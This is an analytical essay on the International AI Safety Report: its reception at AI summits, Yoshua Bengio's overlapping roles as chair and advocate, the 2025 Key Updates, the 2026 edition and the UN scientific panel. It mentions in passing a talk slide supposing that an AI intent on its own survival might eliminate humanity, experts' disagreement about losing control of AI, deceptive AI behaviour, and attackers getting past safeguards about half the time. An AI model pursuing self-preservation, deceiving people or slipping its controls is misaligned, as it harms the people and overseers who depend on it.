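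Of the 30 countries with a member on the report's panel, 24 signed the Paris summit's statement, including Brazil, China and Ireland, which had not adopted the ministers' statement in Seoul. The six that did not sign were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States.

Two explanations seem more likely. France wanted a text about opportunity and inclusion, and mentioning a report on risks would have worked against that. Governments that had just promised to set up a scientific panel at the UN may also have been reluctant to endorse a second one run from London, especially as the statement calls for "avoiding duplication". The UK government had already said in its press release that it would provide the secretariat only until the countries agreed on a long-term international home, and it listed the UN's talks on AI among the forums where they might decide this.

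#### The countries that refused to sign

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union backed the statement, but Business Standard singled out the two prominent countries that refused, the United States and the UK.

Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, quotes both governments in his slides, *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. Britain objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, wanted governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety and warned that regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Knott suspects that words like "inclusive" also put the Americans off.

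Neither objection, as Knott describes it, involves the report. That is unsurprising in the American case, and it shows how little the "backing" in the news stories of 29 January meant. An American official had sat on the panel, but under a president who had since left office.

The UK had commissioned the report and paid for its staff. When it complained that the summit statement was thin on security, it could have cited the report's sections on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Campos and Touzet took the UK's refusal to sign as evidence that it was ready to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park, but if it had been determined to do that, it would probably have made more use of its own report.

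### Verdicts on its influence

After the interim version came out, the Washington think tank Brookings expected the final report to "powerfully shape global AI governance strategies in the coming year".

Knott was blunter in a second set of slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*. He said the report was meant to inform the discussions in Paris and that "that didn't happen!" He thought it was "really good on the science & engineering" and on the politics and economics of AI safety. But he thought it failed to give governments concrete advice on laws, new institutions or funding for enforcement agencies, so it was perhaps no surprise that the summit statement ignored it.

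Knott has a point about usefulness, but it doesn't explain the report's reception in Paris. The interim report had no advice either, and less material for policymakers, yet ministers in Seoul acknowledged it. The reception differed because the two hosts wanted different things from their summits. The rules also forbade the writers to do what Knott asked, although they could have described more existing regulation.

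An account of the summit on a website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the report was long and "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". That is hard to reconcile with the report, which proposes no rules and devotes 57 pages to technical methods of managing risk, which are tools in the ordinary sense. The author was right that the report's mood didn't match the summit's, and may have meant only that.

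Other critics blamed the summit, not the report. Knott attended a workshop of national AI safety institutes where speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and thought participants should have heard more about the report. Knott also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that the statement "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on AI more capable than people. The report would have been poor evidence for such a consensus, because its contributors were divided about whether people might lose control of future systems.

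Its defenders were mostly people who had worked on it. McDermid was encouraged by the contacts he had made and by the general support for working across disciplines. Audrey Plonk of the OECD said at the Renaissance Numérique roundtable that her organisation would keep contributing to later editions. Campos and Touzet also found some comfort in the side events, which they thought showed real progress in research on managing AI risks.

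### Circulation outside the summit

Kyle sent the report to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology, on the day it came out. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) called it "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety" and promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. The letter brought the report to the MPs who scrutinise the government's AI policy directly, rather than through a summit programme, but it doesn't show that they used it. It opens with the government's plan for growth.

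Like the Chinese translation, the Australian page suggests that the report circulated among people who deal with AI policy. Australian officials named the national contributors on it and described the report's purpose for local readers, and they last updated it on 1 June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. A law or regulation that relied on the report's findings would be much stronger evidence of influence, but none of the reactions in the weeks around the summit mentions one.

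## How Yoshua Bengio presented the report

Both editions open by saying that the text does not represent the views of Bengio, the chair, but that he has "ultimate responsibility" for it. These statements are compatible because he is responsible for whether the report summarises the research fairly, and he can do that while holding firmer opinions than the evidence supports. But audiences need to be able to tell when he is speaking for the report and when he is speaking for himself, and around both summits he did both within days of each other.

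### Forewords and press statements

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he expected the writers had missed some perspectives and evidence, and that they had tried to treat disagreement among experts with "intellectual honesty". He did not ask governments to do anything.

Bengio made no policy demands in the second foreword either, but he changed the emphasis. He wrote about better test scores and AI agents, and did not mention that experts disagree. The French and British ministers did, in their joint foreword on the next page. The omission probably wasn't deliberate, since the contributors acknowledge their disagreements one page later.

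Bengio went slightly further in Mila's announcement of 29 January 2025, where he said that AI's risks "must be carefully managed by governments worldwide". The contributors had written only that people could enjoy AI's benefits safely if its risks were managed appropriately, without specifying who should manage them. Bengio named no measure, so his statement hardly counts as a policy recommendation, but the difference might matter to a company that would rather regulate itself.

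### The blog post on the interim report

On 19 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul summit, Bengio introduced the interim report on his website. Most of the post is a fair summary of the report. He wrote that progress could level off at any moment, or accelerate if AI became a tool for AI research, and that every technical method of reducing risk has limitations. He hoped the disagreements would lead to more research.

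The last of Bengio's "main takeaways" is partly his own argument. The interim report concluded that the decisions of societies and governments will determine the future of AI. Bengio repeated this and added that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible, because nobody knows when AI might reach human level. The report also used the word "urgent", but about building consensus and funding research. Bengio was urging societies to steer the technology itself, but a reader of his list would take that for a finding of the 75 experts.

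He also overstated the project's mandate, tracing it to a "resolution taken by 30 countries" and by representatives of the EU and the UN. The countries at Bletchley Park had only agreed to support a report that the UK commissioned.

### The *Science* paper of May 2024

Bengio's most detailed policy proposals came out on 20 May 2024, three days after the interim report and one day before the Seoul summit. In the journal *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wanted more than the mandatory risk assessments that made the news. They proposed:

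- policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows
- "safety cases", in which developers must show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits
- at least a third of the AI research budgets of large companies and public funders for safety and ethical use
- governments ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear.

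None of this could have gone into the interim report.

The paper's timing seems to have been deliberate, or at least its authors' institutions made use of it. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) is a press release about the paper, addressed to the leaders about to meet in Seoul. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) also points out that the paper coincided with the summit. The Oxford release does not mention the interim report or Bengio's chairmanship, so it did not use the report's authority to promote the paper. It did strengthen the paper's language, changing a warning that unchecked progress "could culminate" in a large-scale loss of life and even human extinction to "a very real chance" of this outcome.

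The authors and the press officers both called the paper a "consensus paper", meaning that its 25 authors agreed. A minister following the news that week could have come across both this paper, with Bengio as first author, and the report he chaired, in which the experts did not agree on how likely the extreme risks were.

The report and the paper also had people in common. Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, was an author of the paper and one of its two press contacts. Four of the report's 26 senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were also authors of the paper, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the advisers for the full report. None of the writers of either version of the report was an author of the paper.

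Bengio had warned publicly about AI risks before the paper was published. A first version appeared in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, and the interim report cites it under its earlier title. In 2023 he also signed a one-sentence statement warning that AI could lead to human extinction, one of several open letters mentioned in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. The UK government must have known that it was appointing someone with strong public opinions.

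### From uncertainty to precaution

Bengio set out his reasoning most fully in his next blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, about seven months after he became chair. He starts from the claim that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI at least as capable as people behaves as its developers intend. Meanwhile, companies are racing to build one. Because the worst outcome would be human extinction, he thinks people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to produce very strong evidence, and in his view they haven't. He concludes that the precautionary principle applies, and that it may be worth slowing down and finding "the cure for cancer a bit later".

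Bengio refers readers to the report several times, and does so fairly. For example, he tells them that they will find a diversity of views on loss of control there. The report also supports his starting point to some extent, since the interim version concluded that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI.

As a literature review, the report can establish that experts are uncertain, but it cannot settle who bears the burden of proof. Deciding what to do under uncertainty depends on values as well as evidence. Someone could accept every finding in the report and still think that people who want to slow AI down should have to prove their case first. Bengio mentions that his friend Yann LeCun, a fellow AI researcher, has very different views from his own on some of these issues.

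The precautionary principle appears in the interim report's conclusion. This may be partly due to Bengio, the report's chair, but it is weak evidence of his influence, because the principle is common in environmental policy and the report used it to justify much less than he did.

In a mid-July 2024 interview for the *TIME* profile *Yoshua Bengio*, Pillay (2024) asked Bengio about moving from pure science into "more of a policy advocacy role". Bengio did not object to the description, and said he was still doing research but also spending a lot of time on regulation, the media and talks with governments. Pillay's introduction shows how easily his roles can be confused, since it quotes the *Science* paper on extreme risks and turns in the next sentence to his appointment as chair of the report.

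### What he said in Paris

Bengio spoke at the École normale supérieure on 6 February 2025. According to the AFP story in The Standard, he began with risks that experts widely acknowledge, such as fake content online, and said that evidence was also growing for the risks of biological attacks and cyberattacks. His account is close to what the report contains.

He then went well beyond the report. He called for heavier international regulation and said that without government intervention he didn't know "how we're going to get through this". His greatest fear was that "humanity could disappear within 10 years". The report's contributors had given no such date and disagreed about whether people would lose control of AI at all.

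Some news coverage presented Bengio's opinions as the report's findings. AFP's headline was "International report warns against loss of control over AI", although the fears in the story are Bengio's. The clearest example is a photo caption on the same story at the news site Free Malaysia Today, which wrongly described the report as pushing for "tighter regulations".

Bengio criticised the summit in a post on X, which Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted on 12 February, the day after the summit closed. "Science shows that AI poses major risks", he wrote, and the time horizon required leaders to take them "much more seriously". He added, "The summit missed this opportunity."

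The last sentence is an opinion, and many people at the summit would have disagreed with it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. The claim about the time horizon is more of a problem, because Bengio presented it as a scientific finding. The full report had found evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. He may have meant that leaders should act now even if rapid progress is only possible. That is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the precautionary principle as well as the science. Axios introduced him as a professor and AI pioneer without mentioning the report, which was probably better, since his claim went further than the report did.

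### Whether an advocate should be the chair

The objection to Bengio being both chair and advocate is that his advocacy affects how people receive a neutral report. Some readers may mistake his opinions for the report's findings, as in the Malaysian caption. Readers who disagree with him may dismiss the findings because they think the report only reflects his views.

Press and summit coverage also tied the report to Bengio personally. The Logic called it "Bengio's landmark report" in a May 2024 headline, and the ITU website's account of the Paris summit called it "The Yoshua Bengio Safety Report". Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* described his panel with Fu Ying as a "testy exchange". Bengio sometimes encouraged the association himself. In slides for a talk, posted on the website of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, he argued that the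 "best bet" of an AI intent on its own survival might be to get rid of humanity. The next slide introduces the international report, with its 30 countries and 70 experts.

It is much harder to find evidence that anyone dismissed the report because Bengio chaired it. The leaders' statement in Paris did not mention the report, but the hosts' preference for other subjects is enough to explain that.

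There are three standard replies to the objection:

1. **The people who wrote it.** The writers and senior advisers included sceptics about the larger claims made for AI, such as Arvind Narayanan and, for the full report, Daron Acemoglu. The reply is a good one as far as the drafting goes, especially since no writer had signed the *Science* paper. But Bengio chose the writers and advisers himself.
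2. **The published dissent.** Ciarán Seoighe's objections appeared in the interim report, so a critic could get into print. But he objected that the tone was too negative, which is also what one would expect to hear if an alarmed chair had influenced the text.
3. **Independence.** Bengio wrote in both forewords that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. That protects the text from the government. It offers no protection from the chair.

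All three replies are about how the text was written. They are fairly convincing on that, but they don't answer an objection about how people received it.

When the interim report came out, before Bengio had given any talk on it in Seoul or Paris, the Canadian radio station CJME ran a story that opened by saying that experts could not agree on the risk and that it was uncertain whether AI "will help or harm us". The story named Bengio as chair and called him a "godfather" of AI, but it described the neutral report accurately. His reputation also won the report readers. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford wrote that the report was "no joke" and gave its Turing Award-winning chair as the first reason. A less famous chair might have caused less confusion but would probably have drawn a smaller audience.

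Governments do not seem to have minded much. Eight months after the *Science* paper, the UK government (2025) announced with the full report that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. He later co-chaired a UN scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, and Mila reported that the panel's first preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. In the statements the UN published, Ressa warned of risks "to our species", while Bengio praised the panel's "shared scientific foundation".

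Bengio could easily have reduced the confusion by saying in which role he was speaking. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second edition, the journalist presents his view that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest as the opinion of an AI researcher, not of the chair. Even so, a remark he apparently made as chair, that slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", is close to a call for action. A similar label on his remarks at the École normale supérieure might have prevented the caption.

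### Control over the text and visibility

The summit deadlines gave Bengio little extra control over the text, since the rules of February 2024 already granted him the final word whatever the publication date. The short schedule did leave more to his judgement in the spring of 2024, when few people had time to contest decisions such as the exclusion of companies. In the second round he had to persuade more writers and answer outside reviewers, and only the note on o3 was his alone.

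The summits raised his visibility much more, though he did not always appear as the report's chair. In Seoul, Benjamin Prud'homme spoke for the interim report, while Bengio's online talk that week, which The Millennium Project lists among the parallel sessions, was about the *Science* paper. Bengio therefore took part in the Seoul summit mainly as an advocate. In Paris he spoke as both chair and advocate, sometimes within the same hour, and journalists understandably led with the more frightening material.

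In October 2025, the "Office of the Chair" announced the first Key Update in a press release titled *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, which listed press contacts at Mila and the UK's science department.

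## Updates between summits and the 2026 edition

The next summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after Paris. The organisers again planned a full edition for the weeks beforehand, but this time they also published two short Key Updates, in October and November 2025. The response to these updates gives a rough idea of how much attention the project gets when no summit is near.

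### A planning phase and three publications

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February to July 2025 | Planning phase for the second edition |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and what they mean for risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on risk management and technical safeguards |
| End of November 2025 | Cutoff for evidence in the second edition |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition |
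| 16 to 20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |

The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led the work on the earlier versions, as advisers to the chair for the planning phase. By October, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl had taken over as lead writers.

The longer interval between editions did not give the writers more time. If they started in July, they had four or five months before the cutoff, compared with 202 days for the full report, and they also wrote the Key Updates during those months. Planning took about half of the year, much as it had before the interim report.

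Bengio and colleagues said they published the first Key Update because the field was moving so fast that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. For example, the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of thousands of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, had risen from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. Over the previous year, the tasks that leading systems could complete half the time had grown from those that take a person 18 minutes to those that take over two hours.

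Even a short update can be out of date by the time it is published. The writers reported that the best models solved over 60% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. On publication day, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report added that the figure had passed 70% since the writers finished the text. So the summit calendar can't be the main reason the project's figures go out of date.

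The second Key Update covered safeguards. The chair's office reported in a press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

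The timing of the Key Updates only partly fits the stated reason for them, that important changes happen within weeks. That reason would lead readers to expect an update in the spring of 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public. But the first update came 259 days after the full report, the next 41 days later, and the report's second edition 70 days after that. The planning phase probably explains some of the 259-day gap.

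The Key Updates also look like early instalments of the second edition. Bengio called the first one a "bridge" to the edition due before the Indian summit. The first update's writing group had 14 members besides Privitera and Mindermann, and all 14 also worked on the second edition. The organisers were therefore publishing more often while still following the summit calendar.

### The second edition and the New Delhi summit

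The second edition came out 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened, almost the same interval as before Paris. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis of the edition by the British research institute BISI, calls the timing "deliberate" and lists the edition's length as 220 pages, with 1,451 references.

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about nine weeks old at publication. That is slightly older than in the January 2025 full report, where it was 55 days old. The 2026 contents list has no equivalent of the January 2025 Chair's note on o3. A page near the front describes developments since the previous edition, but it covers the whole year.

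#### A narrower scope

Bengio wrote that, after "extensive consultation", the team had limited the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the full report had covered. He explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new UN scientific panel on AI.

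The environment section, which had grown more than any other in the full report, was left out for reasons of scope, although a smaller scope must also have suited writers who had only a few months.

The 2026 edition also dropped the section on the global AI divide, which went against the interests of India, the summit's host. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and he wanted fair access to computing power and data. If summit hosts were steering the contents, one would expect the section to have stayed. Vaishnaw also credited the writers with reviewing the "concentration of power", which has no section of its own. South Korea's minister had done much the same in his 2024 foreword.

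#### Who took part

The second edition had more outside reviewers than the full report, with 30 civil society organisations, up from 19, and 18 companies, up from 14. The companies included OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list.

The list of governments with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel shrank from 30 countries to 29, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The missing country is the United States, which still had a nominee in July 2025. The list begins with the word "including", so it may not be complete, but it would be odd to leave out the country with the leading AI companies by accident. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), still refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries".

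#### The launch

The chair's office announced that the findings would inform discussions in New Delhi later that month. The announcement made AI systems sound somewhat more capable than the second edition did. It credited AI with completing some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", while the second edition's summary of the year's developments put the figure at about half an hour for tasks that AI agents can complete *reliably*. Both can be true, because systems manage longer tasks if one accepts more failures, but the announcement doesn't explain this.

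Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said in the announcement that trust in AI was crucial to "unlocking its full potential". The British and French ministers had written something similar a year earlier. In his foreword, Narayan wrote that the summit would "showcase" the report.

Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, but that countries can also coordinate informally and that summits "really help that kind of coordination to happen". This claim is weaker and more believable than the one Sunak made for summits in 2023.

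### Coverage with and without a summit

The Key Updates had the same chair and secretariat as the full editions, and many of the same advisers, but were not tied to a summit, so it is tempting to compare the launches.

| | Full report, January 2025 | Key Updates, October and November 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the next summit | 12 days | About 4 months and 3 months | 13 days |
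| Ministers quoted in the announcement | British and French | None | British |
| Examples of press and outside comment | Associated Press, AFP, Euronews, Computer Weekly | An article by Bengio and the two lead writers | Transformer interview, BISI analysis |
| Australian government page | Same day | Same day, for the second Key Update | Same day |

The clearest difference is in the announcements. Bengio is the only person quoted in either release for the Key Updates. Ministers have an obvious reason to comment on a report when they are about to attend a summit, but they seem to have had no such reason in the autumn of 2025.

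Press coverage differs in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. News agencies wrote their own stories about the full report, but the easiest texts to find about the Key Updates come from the project itself. Some of these look like news coverage because the Australian news agency AAP has both press releases on its website, with a note that it had no part in writing them.

The Australian government responded to each publication in the same way. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Second key update* (2025) went up on the day of publication and named the Australian contributors, as the page for the full report had done. The department did the same for the second edition with *International AI safety report 2026*, which is dated 3 February 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026. So officials who work on AI policy may not need a summit to notice the project. But Australia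 has a panel member and several reviewers to promote, and many governments may have published nothing.

The direction of the difference is believable, but there are too few cases to measure its size. A count in a news database could turn up stories about the Key Updates that a search misses. The Key Updates were also short and covered only part of the subject, so editors had less reason to report them even if the dates had been better. The full report was the first of its kind and came out in the week when DeepSeek was on front pages, which helped it as much as the Paris summit did, perhaps more.

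A later story from Kenya also suggests that the report can get news coverage without a summit. In September 2026, seven months after the second edition was published and with no summit near, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* described the edition's findings at length after a presentation at Daystar University. The journalist wrote that the report was "released" there. A local event like this would probably not have drawn coverage from the Associated Press.

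### Proposals for other schedules

#### A fast report and a slow one

In August 2024, when the project had a mandate for only one more report, Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate processes. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment grew out of a workshop that Carnegie held in July with the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School.

They wanted the UN to produce a broad assessment of AI, including its benefits, every few years. Governments would help write and negotiate the text, as they do at the IPCC. At the IPCC's usual pace of five to seven years per assessment, a report commissioned at Bletchley Park would come out between late 2028 and late 2030. They argued that the negotiation was still worthwhile because officials who take part are more likely to accept the findings and act on them.

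A different body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. This is close to the existing project, except that Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent host with long-term funding. They compared three:

| Possible host | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
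| Network of national AI safety institutes | Technical knowledge and contacts with AI companies | Few members, mostly wealthy and friendly with each other |
| OECD | Long record of yearly expert reports | 38 mostly rich members, with little chance of China joining as an equal |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations | Independence and wide membership | Funding that often depends on individual projects |

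They also warned against linking the two reports too closely. If the fast report had to wait for the UN, delays in one would hold up the other, and the scientists might come under pressure to make their findings match. They saw summits as useful occasions for joint events.

The proposal handles the tension between speed and political support well, because ministers would not have to agree on the wording of the annual report, and the text they did agree on would not have to keep up with the latest model. It would still not solve the cutoff problem, since even the first Key Update was out of date on one important figure by the day it appeared.

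Part of the proposal came true without a new host. The second edition appeared about a year after the full report, and the UK AI Security Institute and Mila still ran the secretariat. The paper may have influenced the report through co-authors who worked on it. Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, is probably the same Claire Dennis who was in the secretariat for the first Key Update. Two other co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, were writers of the second edition.

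#### Consensus at a scientific conference

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) was more sceptical about summits. NeurIPS is a leading annual AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it shows. He thinks the International AI Safety Report synthesises evidence better than anything else available, but that nobody is forming a consensus.

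He did not want the report to take on that job too, because synthesis already occupied more than a hundred people for many months. He did not think summits could do it either, because their discussions are not detailed enough and are too closely tied to politics. His example is the change in the American position. At Bletchley Park, Vice-President Kamala Harris talked about addressing the "full spectrum" of AI risk, but in Paris her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

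Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS run pilots modelled on parts of the IPCC's process. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood and record the differing interpretations.

The argument about summits is convincing, since two days of ministerial sessions are a poor setting for deciding how likely loss of control is. But NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, as Bommasani acknowledges. He believes conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. A conference of researchers also has no ministers present, so it might produce better agreement but reach a smaller audience.

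His proposal would also change the report less than it first seems to, because he wanted the summits to continue and the report to go on synthesising evidence. Bommasani helped write the second edition, yet even he repeats the mistake of describing the full report as having the "endorsement of 30 nations".

### The UN panel and its calendar

Bommasani finished his paper before the UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He added in a footnote that the panel's role might be at risk after President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025. The panel has since started work, with Bengio as co-chair. Its 40 members serve for three years, independently of governments and companies.

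The UN has repeated the pattern of 2024. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, a fuller report will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In between, the panel plans thematic briefs on fast-moving subjects, which seem similar to the Key Updates.

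Delegates in Geneva thus had one more day than those in Seoul had with the interim report. They did get better language support, since the panel offers its summary in all six official UN languages. The audience was also much larger. Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reports that several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part.

Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, fearing that it would weaken the treatment of risk without winning the political support that comes from involving governments. The UN panel is close to such a process and runs on a yearly cycle, so there are now two expert reports, both led by Bengio.

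The two reports partly divide the subject between them. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's seven areas include the environment, human rights, the economy and child safety, which covers some of what the second edition dropped. But the panel also covers security and the reliability of AI, and Bengio's statement at the launch was about deceptive behaviour and catastrophic harm. Given this overlap, a government official could reasonably ask why both reports are necessary.

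The publicity didn't help answer that question. The panel calls its report "first-of-its-kind", and Reuters, in a story that Hong Kong's The Standard ran as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. By then, Bengio had already chaired two full editions of the International AI Safety Report. The UN's claim is defensible if "global" means that the panel's members come from every region of the world, but a reader would not guess that the earlier reports existed.

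### Geneva in 2027 and a third edition

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside the ITU's yearly AI for Good conference. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, safe use of AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reported that the Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the summit and has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

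The 2027 Geneva summit will be more modest than the one in Paris. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the government has a budget of about six million francs and, to save money, will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government. A report launched just before the summit would reach ministers and officials, but probably fewer of the journalists who follow presidents.

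The project did not seem to have announced a third edition by early October 2026. It had apparently not started a new series of Key Updates after the second edition either, since the Australian page on the second Key Update, last revised in June 2026, still listed only two.

Timing the third edition is harder than before because New Delhi and Geneva are 16 months apart, the longest gap between summits so far. If the organisers keep publishing yearly, the third edition would come out around February 2027 with no summit to launch it. As a full edition, it would be a fairer test than the Key Updates of whether the report can attract attention on its own. If the organisers wait for Geneva, the evidence in the second edition will be about a year and a half old by then, and Bengio will have two major reports due within weeks of each other, since the UN panel's next report is due in May.
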